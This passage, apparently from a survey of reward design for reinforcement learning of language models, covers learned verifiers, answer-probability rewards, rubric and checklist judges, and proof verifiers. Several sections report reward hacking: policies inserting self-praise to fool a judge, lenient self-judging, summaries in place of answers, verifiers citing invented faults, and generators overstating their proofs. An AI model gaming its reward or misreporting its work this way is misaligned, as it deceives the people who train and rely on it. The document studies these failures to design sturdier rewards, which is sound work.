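They then trained a policy using the 3-billion-parameter xVerify as the second stage of the hybrid. The training reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle reward throughout, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME reached 21.7%, compared with 20.4% for the best earlier hybrid. They therefore recommend classifiers, and suggest that misleading text can influence a written analysis before the verdict.

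The explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate it, because this xVerify model is also twice as large as the verifier that failed and was trained on a more varied set of answers with human-checked labels. The same tricks also fooled the unmodified reasoning model in the probes, yet no policy exploited them in training. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the weakness. If so, a stronger policy could exploit a verifier that looked safe in their runs.

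### How much a better verifier is worth

Rule-based checkers discard useful training signal by rejecting many correct answers. Xu and colleagues had two language models judge 226,000 answers that a common rule-based checker had rejected, and both models judged 38.5% of them correct. A manual check of 200 of those found one mistake. Early in training, the rule-based checker found no correct answer for 50% of prompts, compared with 35% when the language models judged the answers. On the 15% of prompts that account for the difference, the policy had solved the problem at least once, but every reward was zero, so GRPO learned nothing from them.

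The proposed remedy, TinyV, is a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier that runs only after the rule rejects an answer and adds about 6% overhead to training. It raised average accuracy from 51.82% to 54.46% for one policy and from 57.17% to 59.97% for another.

Most of that gain comes from one of the four benchmarks, a set of 250 questions that Xu and colleagues chose because their answers are hard to match with rules. The first policy improved by 10 points on that benchmark, but by an average of only 0.2 on the other three. The second policy improved by an average of 1.6 on those three. These averages may understate the benefit, because the researchers graded the three benchmarks with the same rule, which still counts unusual right answers as wrong. But they also chose training questions on which the rule was known to fail, so the effect would probably be smaller on a typical dataset. Gupta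 and Joshi also point out that nobody has reported TinyV's own false-positive rate.

Gupta and Joshi report an even smaller gain from xVerify. Using it as the reward improved on Math-Verify by only 0.8 points, although it was about 31 points more accurate than Math-Verify on xVerify's own test set. This may be partly because policies adapt to the rule. In the xVerify runs, they learned to put their answers in the box that Math-Verify looks for. Once a policy does this, the rule makes fewer mistakes, so a more tolerant verifier has less to correct. This adaptation is harder when the answer is a phrase, because no single format makes two wordings match.

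### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called VeriFree. The policy writes its reasoning, and the trainer puts the reference answer where the policy's own answer would go. The reward is the probability that the policy assigns to the reference answer after that reasoning. Computing it takes a single pass through the policy, with no second model in memory.

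Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the reasoning, $y$ the policy's answer and $y^*$ the reference, and write $\pi$ for the policy's probabilities. Suppose that exactly one string counts as correct. An exact-match checker then gives 1 if $y = y^*$ and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward is

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\sum_y \pi(y \mid x, z)\,\mathbf{1}\{y = y^*\}\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\pi(y^* \mid x, z)\big]$$

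Only the reference answer's term in the sum is nonzero, so rewarding the reasoning with $\pi(y^* \mid x, z)$ gives the same expected reward as sampling an answer and checking it.

VeriFree's reward is also less noisy than the reward from checking a sampled answer. If the policy would give the reference answer 30% of the time after some piece of reasoning, a sampled answer earns 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, which has a variance of 0.21. VeriFree gives that reasoning a reward of 0.3 every time.

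The same argument works for the gradient, the direction in which training changes the policy. With exact matching, one sampled rollout gives the estimate

$$\hat G = \mathbf{1}\{y = y^*\}\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x) + \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x, z)\big]$$

Now hold the reasoning fixed and average over all the answers that could follow it. Again only the reference contributes:

$$\mathbb{E}_y[\hat G \mid z] = \pi(y^* \mid x, z)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x) + \nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x, z)\big]$$

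The right-hand side is VeriFree's gradient estimate. The variance of $\hat G$ equals the variance of this average plus the variance from sampling the answer. The second term cannot be negative, so VeriFree's estimate never has higher variance than the exact-match one. Statisticians call this step Rao–Blackwellization.

The first term in the brackets makes reasoning that leads to the reference more likely. The second trains the policy to write the reference after that reasoning, weighted by how well the reasoning already supports it. Two earlier methods always gave the second term full weight. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example in which the reasoning concludes there are 7 apples but the reference answer is 6. Full weight trains the policy to write 6 anyway, which teaches it to ignore its reasoning.

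In the reported experiments, VeriFree roughly matched training with General-Reasoner's verifier. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, it scored 67.2 against 65.9 with an 8-billion-parameter policy, 63.5 against 63.0 with 4 billion, and 46.9 against 47.0 with 1.7 billion. The verifier runs could have been a stronger baseline, since they had no rule-based first stage and kept the length penalty.

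The derivation covers only questions with one correct string. When 0.5 and 1/2 are both right, the exact expected reward is the sum of their probabilities, but VeriFree counts only the form in the answer key. Zhou and colleagues tried adding equivalent answers to a mathematics dataset and saw a slight improvement. This result is weak evidence about prose answers, which can have far more variants. They also removed every training question whose reference answer was seven tokens or longer, and their main tests were multiple choice, where wording hardly matters.

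### Averaging token probabilities instead of multiplying them

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so one unlikely token can make the score very low. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the mean of the token probabilities instead.

Suppose the reference is "reduced blood flow" and each word is one token. One rollout reasons its way to exactly that phrase. Another reaches the same conclusion but is about to write "decreased", and a third concludes, wrongly, that the cause is muscle damage. The policy might assign these probabilities to the reference:

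| The reasoning leads to | reduced | blood | flow | Product | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reduced blood flow" | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.684 | 0.883 |
| "decreased blood flow" | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.043 | 0.633 |
| "muscle damage" | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.353 |

The synonym cuts the product by 94%, so a right answer scores almost as badly as the wrong one. It cuts the mean by only 28%, leaving it roughly halfway between the two. Adjusting the product for length by taking its cube root still leaves a drop of about 60%.

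Longer references make the problem worse. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.48 for seven tokens and about 0.00003 for a hundred, while the mean stays at 0.9. When Yu and colleagues replaced the mean with the product, accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%, below the 41.4% the policy had scored before training.

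The mean is usable on long answers, but it is a poor measure of whether they are right. It is not the probability of any event, so the equality with exact matching no longer holds. It also gives credit for words that are easy to guess. The wrong rollout above gets 0.353 mostly because "flow" is a likely word after "blood", regardless of the reasoning. In a long reference, many tokens are predictable, and the few that decide whether the answer is right can have little effect on the average.

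To remove the part of the score that doesn't come from the reasoning, RLPR subtracts the score that the reference gets with no reasoning, then clips the result to between 0 and 1. If that baseline were 0.30, the three rollouts would get 0.583, 0.333 and 0.053. In GRPO, subtracting the same number from every rollout in a group doesn't change the advantages, because the group mean cancels it. The correction can affect training only through the clipping, which gives zero to every rollout whose reasoning made the reference less likely than it would be with no reasoning. Removing the correction lowered the TheoremQA score by 2.7 points. RLPR also skips prompts on which the rewards barely differ, the counterpart of dropping groups that are all right or all wrong, and this added 2.9 points.

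Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 questions outside mathematics and averaged its accuracy over seven benchmarks. RLPR reached 53.6, compared with 52.6 for a rule-based reward on general questions, 52.0 for the published General-Reasoner policy and 49.4 for their own run of VeriFree. RLPR led the rule-based reward by only 1.0 point with Qwen, but by 3.8 points with a Llama policy (42.3 against 38.5). As with xVerify, a reward that is much better at recognising right answers can still improve the policy only a little.

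### Choosing between comparison and probability

To test the rewards directly, Yu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 50 general questions and 50 mathematics questions and had people label them. They computed each reward's ROC-AUC, the chance that it ranks a right answer above a wrong one, with ties counting as half. On the general questions, the rule scored 0.61 and General-Reasoner's verifier scored 0.69, while Gupta and Joshi put RLPR at about 0.90. On mathematics, the rule scored 0.95 and the verifier 0.92, leaving much less room for improvement.

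This is good evidence that answer probability carries information the other rewards miss, but the measure favours graded scores because a pass-or-fail reward produces many ties. A rule that never accepted a wrong answer and recognised 22% of right ones would score 0.61, even though every answer it rewarded was correct. The sample is also small. Its answers came from a policy trained against a rule-based reward, so the comparison doesn't show how well RLPR or the verifier would rank answers from a policy trained against them.

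Gupta and Joshi note that probability rewards still give too little credit to correct paraphrases. GRPO can turn a modest difference in reward into a large difference in advantage. If a group contained only the first two rollouts in the blood-flow example, both correct, their advantages would be +1 and −1, and training would favour the answer key's wording. A verifier that recognised the synonym would give both rollouts the same reward, so the group would not change the policy.

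| Reward | Main error | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Matching rule | Rejects right answers in another form | Almost none |
| Rule, then a learned verifier | May accept wrong answers, including ones the policy learns to produce | A second model; 6% with TinyV, 25.7% in Huang and colleagues' hybrid |
| Probability of the whole reference (VeriFree) | Counts only one wording as correct | One more pass through the policy |
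| Mean token probability (RLPR) | Undervalues paraphrases and credits predictable words | One more pass, plus a baseline for each prompt |

For mathematics with short answers, a repaired rule is the obvious first choice, backed by a classifier if audits show many wrong rejections. Adding RLPR to a rule there raised the score on TheoremQA by 4.0 points but lowered it by 1.0 on Minerva, another set of quantitative questions. For short factual answers in other subjects, a hybrid tolerates variation in wording best, but the trainer has to monitor an oracle reward for the kind of break that Huang and colleagues saw. VeriFree avoids that risk because it has no separate verifier to exploit, and it suits short references with one natural form. RLPR is the better of the two when references are a phrase or a sentence long.

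All of these rewards depend on the reference being right, and none of them checks whether the reasoning is valid. They also need a reference for every question, unlike methods that reward next-token prediction on raw text. Most importantly, they rely on one reference to represent every good answer. This usually works for a physics problem but often fails for advice to a patient, because two good replies can differ in what they recommend as well as in wording.

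## When quality can be listed: rubrics graded by a model

A rubric replaces the single reference answer with a list of weighted criteria that any good reply should meet. The idea comes from educational assessment, according to Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models. Turning a rubric into a reward takes four steps:

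1. Write or generate a list of criteria for each prompt.
2. Give each criterion a weight, with negative weights for faults.
3. Ask a judge model which criteria each rollout meets.
4. Combine the verdicts into one number, which GRPO uses like any other reward.

One medical rubric from Gunjal and colleagues covers a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because rapid correction is dangerous. The rubric gives 5 points for applying the formula, 5 for recommending about 150, 4 for explaining why the first dose is only partial, and 8 for supporting details. A reply that prescribed the full 780 could still earn 8 of the 22 points, for applying the formula and using the patient's data correctly.

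### Two ways to score a fault

Suppose a parent asks how to treat a toddler's fever. The rubric gives 5 points for explaining when to seek urgent care, 3 for dosing by weight and 2 for plain language, and takes off 4 for recommending aspirin, which is unsafe for young children. A reply explains when to seek urgent care and uses plain language, but recommends aspirin.

HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics, divides the points earned by the total positive weight and clips the result to between 0 and 1, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) sets out in pseudocode:

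$$r = \frac{5 + 2 - 4}{5 + 3 + 2} = 0.3$$

Gunjal and colleagues phrase each fault as something to avoid, such as "does not recommend aspirin", and give credit for avoiding it:

$$r = \frac{5 + 2 + 0}{5 + 3 + 2 + 4} = 0.5$$

The difference doesn't affect GRPO training if the HealthBench score isn't clipped. Let $P$ be the total positive weight, $N$ the total weight of the faults and $s$ the HealthBench score before clipping. The score with credit for avoided faults is then $(Ps + N)/(P + N)$. $P$ and $N$ are constant for any one prompt, so this score is $s$ with a shift and a change of scale. GRPO removes both when it subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation.

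Clipping is what makes the two formulas train differently. Here are four replies to the parent, treated as one group:

| Reply | HealthBench score | Score with credit for avoided faults | Advantage, HealthBench | Advantage, avoided faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent care, plain language, no aspirin | 0.70 | 0.79 | +1.57 | +1.36 |
| Urgent care, plain language, aspirin | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.17 | +0.37 |
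| Nothing useful, no aspirin | 0 | 0.29 | −0.87 | −0.37 |
| Nothing useful, aspirin | 0 | 0 | −0.87 | −1.36 |

Clipping gives useless and dangerous replies the same reward of zero. If every reply in a group scored zero or less before clipping, the policy would learn nothing from that group, even if some replies were much worse than others. Under both formulas, training makes the helpful reply that recommends aspirin more likely, because it scores above the group average.

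Giving credit for avoided faults shrinks every difference in this example to 10/14 of its size. If the trainer doesn't divide by the standard deviation, prompts with many listed faults therefore have less influence on the policy.

### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues built about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 science prompts, with an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science rubrics, both with access to the reference answer. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

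"Rubrics as Rewards" compared two ways of combining the criteria. In explicit aggregation, the judge rules on each criterion separately and a formula combines the rulings, using weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall, with relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, over a judge that gave the same kind of rating without a rubric. Explicit aggregation makes it easier to trace a low reward to a particular criterion.

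GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the HealthBench evaluation, so some of the 31% may come from fitting that judge's biases. The multiple-choice result is smaller, but its scoring doesn't depend on those biases.

A separate experiment trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. It shows where the benefit comes from:

| What the judge used during training | HealthBench score (%) |
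|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9 |
| The reference answer | 31.7 |
| A model's rubric, written without the reference | 32.0 |
| A human-written rubric | 34.8 |
| A model's rubric, written with the reference | 35.9 |

Using a rubric written without a reference answer improved results by about 8 points over an unaided rating. Letting the model see the reference while writing the rubric added another 3.9 points. A model that writes better rubrics can make up part of that difference. In a related comparison, a policy trained with rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without references scored 34.2%, compared with 32.4% for one trained with o3-mini's.

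The details of the weighting mattered less. Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls didn't help because models struggle to predict which mistakes a policy will make. The wording of the pitfalls may also play a part. One of their published medical pitfalls describes the fault itself, a failure to mention the risks of rapid correction, so under the explicit formula a judge that read it literally would reward the omission.

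### Partial credit and repeated verdicts

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse a learned checklist reward is than an exact one. They used instructions that a program can check, but trained without access to the program. DeepSeek-R1 turned each instruction into a list of yes-or-no questions, a judge answered them, and the reward was the fraction answered yes. For example, if a reply has to be about Paris, consist of three bullet points and avoid the word "travel", meeting only two of these requirements earns 2/3, while a strict checker would give 0.

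If the judge's errors on different items are independent, averaging $K$ verdicts cuts the variance to at most $1/(4K)$, compared with up to $1/4$ for a single verdict. But averaging also gives partial credit, which changes the goal because the policy now earns reward for replies that fail the instruction. Adding more items reduces the noise but doesn't remove this bias.

A judge that samples its output can also give different verdicts on the same item. Dash and colleagues ask the judge $J$ times and count the item as met if the share of yes verdicts reaches a threshold. With eight votes and a threshold of 0.75, an item needs six. Voting averages out random errors but not mistakes that the judge makes every time. It also multiplies the number of judgements, to 384 per prompt with eight rollouts, six items and eight votes per item.

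In one experiment, the policy judged its own replies by repeated votes. Without safeguards, a policy can raise its reward this way by judging more leniently, and its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. Labelled examples for the judge and a penalty on yes votes for failed replies prevented the fall. With both in place, increasing the number of votes from three to eight raised the score from 76.27% to 77.02%.

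Separate judges worked much better, even with one verdict per item. Training raised the score from 73.89% to 84.20% with a 20-billion-parameter judge and 85.00% with a 120-billion-parameter one, compared with 88.92% for the exact checker. Shorter runs of 200 steps separated the effect of the checklist from that of the judge:

| Source of the checklist | 20B judge | 120B judge |
|---|---|---|
| The untrained policy | 75.07 | 80.97 |
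| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.41 | 84.00 |
| The instruction's true constraints | 85.90 | 86.58 |

The exact checker reached 87.20% at the same point. With DeepSeek-R1's checklists and the larger judge, a perfect checklist would add 2.58 points, and a perfect judge would then add only 0.62, so most of the remaining loss came from wrong questions in the checklists.

Splitting the instruction into items helps a weak judge most. With the 20B judge, the trained policy scored 84.20% when the judge used a checklist and 80.80% when it gave one overall verdict. With the 120B judge, the overall verdict did slightly better (85.58% against 85.00%). These instructions divide into separate requirements more neatly than an essay does.

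### Giving the checkable criteria to code

A rubric often mixes facts that a program could check with qualities that it could not. For questions about images, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) graded the two kinds of criteria differently in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, a study from Huawei. For a checkable criterion, a language model extracts the relevant value from the reply, such as a time or a position in the image, and code compares it with the target. A judge handles the other criteria. In the data they used to train this grading model, 61% of the criteria were checkable.

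They also restricted the grading model's inputs. The extractor doesn't get the target value, because it might copy the target instead of reading the reply. Neither the extractor nor the judge gets the image, because the model might work out the answer itself and credit a reply that never gave it. The extractor must also return a value instead of judging the reply. A criterion such as "correctly states that the man is left of the bicycle" can't count as checkable, because the model would make the judgement and the code would only read it.

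The final reward is a weighted sum, but it drops to zero if the reply fails any essential criterion. In the acidosis example, if giving a safe dose were an essential criterion, a reply that prescribed 780 would get zero reward, however well it showed its working.

Across three training sets, this reward raised the average score on 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points over checking only the final answer. The method changed the rubric, the grading and the aggregation together, so these gains don't show what the code contributed. In an audit of the grader, removing the code barely changed accuracy on ordinary replies (95.3%, against 95.0% with it), but raised the false positive rate from 11.5% to 15.1% on replies that never gave a final answer and from 18.0% to 21.2% on replies written to fool the grader. The code therefore reduced the errors that a policy is most likely to exploit, but many remained.

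*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) combines a rubric-based reward with a rule-based one. The Qwen Team trained a model to predict how a terminal, website or other environment would respond to an agent's action. A judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality, and its reward is five times the average score. Some of the data also comes with code that gives 0 or 25 for correctness. The team mixed the judge's reward and the code's reward in a 9 to 1 ratio.

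The policy learned to insert praise for itself into its predictions, such as a remark that the operation had filled in every field correctly. The praise didn't affect the code, but the code made up a tenth of the mix and could not easily outweigh a fooled judge. The team also told the judge to require an exact match wherever the true output was predictable, and showed it only the prediction, without the policy's reasoning. Two simpler rewards did worse. Training was slow when the judge chose which of two predictions was closer to the real output. It barely worked when the judge decided whether a prediction could have come from a real environment, partly because the judge rejected too many accurate predictions.

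### A less accurate judge that trained better policies

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) generated checklists for 130,000 real user instructions. A 72-billion-parameter model read replies of varying quality, listed the ways a reply could fail, and gave each item a weight from 0 to 100. The same model scored each reply on each item 25 times, and the researchers averaged the scores. Where a program could check an item exactly, they averaged the program's result with the model's average score.

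The researchers used the scores to choose the better of two replies and trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other. The policy therefore never trained against the judge in a live loop. Even so, early versions learned to write an overview of the answer instead of the answer, and the researchers had to add to every checklist a criterion requiring a direct response.

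RewardBench tests how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers. Gupta and Joshi note that the checklist judge was less accurate on it than specialised reward models, yet training with the judge produced better policies. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, training with the checklist judge raised the average score from 77.3 to 78.6, while training with two specialised reward models lowered it to about 76. On InFoBench, another instruction-following test, the checklist policy scored 84.1, and the policies trained with the specialised models scored 82.0 and 83.5.

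The most likely reason is that RewardBench measures general preference, whereas these tests measure whether a reply meets the instruction's requirements, which the checklist spells out. The results on AlpacaEval, which compares replies by overall preference, fit this explanation, since one of the reward models beat the checklist there by a large margin. The choice of training data may also have helped. Viswanathan and colleagues kept only the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item, so the judge had few close calls to make and each pair gave a clear training signal.

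The clearest evidence that the checklist itself helps comes from training with the same 72B judge but no checklist. The policy's InFoBench score then fell from 78.1 to 76.1.

### Who writes the rubric, and at what cost

A rubric encodes human judgement, because people either write the criteria for a good reply or supply the instructions and reference answers from which a model writes them. The policy loses no reward for a fault that the rubric doesn't list. Gupta and Joshi call this a specification error, and a more accurate judge does not fix it. Scale AI has since studied how policies exploit these gaps.

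Experts are the most direct source of criteria and the most expensive. For *PRBench*, a benchmark of legal and financial questions, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 professionals, who wrote 19,356 criteria for 1,100 tasks. A second expert reviewed the work, and independent experts agreed that 93.9% of the criteria were valid. With as many criteria per prompt, a training set of 20,000 prompts would need about 350,000 criteria. Experts also disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion. Their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.59, about the same as that between the best judge models and the experts.

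Using one rubric for every prompt can reduce the expert time needed. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a model at the investment company Vanguard to rewrite search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria, tested these against expert grades they had held back, and combined the rubric score with a computed measure of search quality.

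A graded reward also gives GRPO more to learn from. If the policy succeeds 10% of the time on a prompt, a group of eight rollouts contains no success 43% of the time, and GRPO learns nothing from that group under a pass-or-fail reward. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, rewards varied within 44% of groups under the combined reward, but only 6.5% under a pass-or-fail one. The gains on two measures of the top three search results were up to 6% and 6.7%, but they reflect the graded search measure as well as the experts' rubric.

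Models can write a separate rubric for every prompt cheaply, though Gunjal and colleagues' results suggest that they still need reference answers to write the best ones. Gunjal and colleagues also found that rubrics written for each prompt did better than a generic list of criteria. *Rubric Curriculum RL* found the opposite on HealthBench, where 13 fixed criteria improved the policy by 14.6%, against 13.5% for prompt-specific rubrics. But people had derived those 13 criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics, so the criteria suited the test unusually well.

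That method also introduced the criteria one at a time, because overall story quality peaked after about 100 steps of training on a single criterion and then declined. Its judge, a frozen copy of the original policy, compares every pair of rollouts on each active criterion. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size, so eight rollouts and 13 criteria take at least 364 comparisons per prompt. Scoring each rollout separately would take 104 verdicts.

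Several methods revise the rubric as the policy changes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of replies during training to find criteria that the original list missed. This improved on human-written rubrics alone by up to 8 percentage points. *RARE* (2026) replaces criteria that have stopped separating good replies from better ones, then rescores the current rollouts before updating the policy. It keeps the number of criteria and their maximum scores fixed so that the reward stays on the same scale.

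Revision takes extra model calls and makes training harder to reproduce. *MetaRubric* (2026) revised 45.2% of its HealthBench criteria during training and raised accuracy on the hard subset from 8.83 to 13.02. Training a new policy on the finished rubric from the start reached 9.04, recovering only about 5% of the gain. On a dental-imaging benchmark, the finished rubric recovered 20.7% of the gain. This is probably because each revision targeted the mistakes the policy was making at the time, so reproducing the result would take the whole sequence of rubrics.

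## When faults must be found: training a verifier for proofs

A verifier for proofs has to read the argument and find any faults in it. A rubric, which lists what a good reply should contain, is of limited use here because nobody can list in advance which line will be unjustified. A reference solution isn't enough either, since a valid proof may take a different route. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier without reference solutions, then used its scores to reward a model that writes proofs.

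### Right score, invented fault

The DeepSeek team collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. A general reasoning model wrote the proofs, revising each one over several rounds because its first drafts were short and full of errors. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to complete and rigorous proofs, 0.5 to sound proofs with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to fatally flawed ones.

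The verifier reads a problem and a proof, describes any faults and ends with a score $s'$. If the experts' score is $s$, its reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times (1 - |s' - s|)$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the response contains certain fixed phrases and a score, and 0 otherwise.

This reward has a loophole. Suppose the experts gave a proof 0 because it assumes without argument that a function is continuous. A verifier that also gives the proof 0, but reports a valid inequality on another line as the fault, gets the full reward. This can happen only with flawed proofs, since the correct analysis of a perfect proof reports no faults.

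Models often reject proofs for bad reasons even without training on such a reward. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had models judge 888 proofs in university-level mathematics and compared their analyses with experts'. Of the invalid proofs, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3%, but it rejected only 55.1% with an adequate explanation. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore had a wrong or incomplete rationale.

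### Checking the complaint

To close the loophole, mathematicians also scored the verifier's analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier on those scores. It checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the verifier's score. The verifier's reward then becomes

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $R_{\text{score}}$ is the $1 - |s' - s|$ from before and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's rating of the analysis. Because the terms are multiplied, a correct score supported by an invented fault can now earn nothing.

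The average quality of the verifier's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of scoring accuracy. But the meta-verifier produced both these quality ratings and the reward, so part of the rise may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts. The meta-verifier's own training also rewarded only its format and score, so it too could learn to give the right score for the wrong reasons. Shao and colleagues rely on the meta-verifier's task being easier, since confirming a reported fault takes less skill than finding one.

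Kong and colleagues tested the idea more directly by training the same 35-billion-parameter model once with each of two rewards. The model rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs when they rewarded only the verdict. When they also rewarded the analysis, it rejected 72.1% and accepted slightly more of the valid proofs. Their meta-verifier's task was easier than DeepSeek's because it compared each analysis with one that an expert had written. Its assessments matched human ones 96.7% of the time, but this design requires an expert's analysis of every training proof.

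### Paying the generator to admit failure

The proof generator had a related problem. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found faults. They therefore trained it to follow each proof with a self-assessment in the verifier's format. If the verifier gives the proof $s$ and the generator gives itself $s'$, the reward is

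$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times \big[\,0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,R_{\text{meta}}\,\big]$$

Assuming that the format is right and the meta-verifier gives every accurate self-assessment full marks, the rewards work out as follows:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, with the real faults named | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, with the real gaps named | 0.62 |
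| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The generator can't do well by writing bad proofs and admitting their faults, because a correct proof earns at least 0.76 regardless of the self-assessment that comes with it. But the small reward for honest self-assessment matters a great deal on problems that are too hard for the generator. When all eight rollouts in a group fail, the proof score alone gives GRPO nothing to learn from. If two of the eight admit their faults and the rest claim success, those two get an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, the same as if two had solved the problem.

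However, the reward does not train the generator to express precise degrees of confidence. If the generator thinks its proof has a 60% chance of deserving 1 and otherwise deserves 0, it maximizes its expected reward by claiming 1, because the penalty is proportional to the error.

### Labelling new proofs without people

A fixed verifier becomes less useful as the generator improves. *Variation in Verification* paired 15 verifiers with 15 generators, and *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that the verifiers caught far fewer wrong responses from the stronger generators. Gupta and Joshi cite a fall from 0.68 to 0.17 in the share caught. The verifier therefore needs labels for the generator's latest proofs, whose errors are also the hardest for people to find. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling in four steps:

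1. The verifier analyses each proof $n$ times independently.
2. For every analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier makes $m$ assessments. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of them confirm it.
3. If at least $k$ of the analyses that gave the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no analysis found a genuine fault, the label is 1. In any remaining case, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

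Repeating the analysis helps because a subtle fault may show up in only a few attempts. If the verifier finds the fault 20% of the time, 16 independent attempts have a 97% chance of catching it at least once, while a majority vote would almost certainly pass the proof. The meta-verifier keeps good proofs from being rejected over imaginary faults raised in the extra attempts.

This procedure replaced human annotation entirely in the last two training iterations. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgements, but give no figure. The main risk is that the verifier never detects some kind of fault. A proof with only that kind of fault gets a label of 1, and the next verifier learns to accept it. The meta-verifier can't prevent this because it reviews only the faults that the verifier reports.

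### What stays hand-written

DeepSeekMath-V2 is good evidence that much of a difficult check can be learned. People supplied the first scores, and the system then produced its own labels for harder proofs. But the grading standard stayed hand-written throughout. People chose its three score levels and wrote the instructions that define them. The generator's prompt contains the same standard.

Under one of those instructions, a proof that cites a published result cannot score 1 unless it also proves that result. This is a sensible way to stop a model from citing a result to avoid solving an olympiad problem. Applied to research mathematics, it would lower the scores of most good papers. The rule would be a specification error there, and training the verifier better would only make it enforce the rule more consistently.

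Written standards also leave room for disagreement. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had two experts use detailed marking schemes to give 48 solutions a mark out of 7. The experts gave the same mark for 58% of the solutions and were within one point for 85%. Even so, they agreed with each other more closely than any of the 20 models tested agreed with the human marks.

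### Contest results and their graders

Some of DeepSeek's November 2025 results came from mathematicians and others from the system's own verifier. The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble* gives the figures for IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems.

| Test | Result | Graded by |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Experts |
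| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | Experts |
| Putnam 2024 (US undergraduates) | 118 of 120 points; best human score 90 | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench | 99.0% on the basic half, 61.9% on the advanced half | Experts |
| 91 in-house problems | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | Its own verifier |
| Olympiad shortlist 2024 | Scores rose with more rounds of revision | Its own verifier |

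The expert grades are much stronger evidence because they serve as an oracle reward. The last two results are closer to a training reward because the generator had learned to satisfy this line of verifiers. An independent automatic grader can also be too generous. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) averaged 64 grades per proof from another DeepSeek model and reported 73.8% on the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench, compared with 61.9% from the experts. A different scoring rule gave 57.7%.

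The three contest scores also took a great deal of computation. For each problem, the system wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 analyses before the first revision. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. The experts saw only the highest-scoring proof. For every fully solved problem, that proof had passed all 64 checks, and on the others the generator usually identified the real faults in its own work. This is encouraging evidence about the verifier when it checks a proof many times, but weaker evidence about the rewards it gave during training.

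### Accepting a proof only if every pass accepts it

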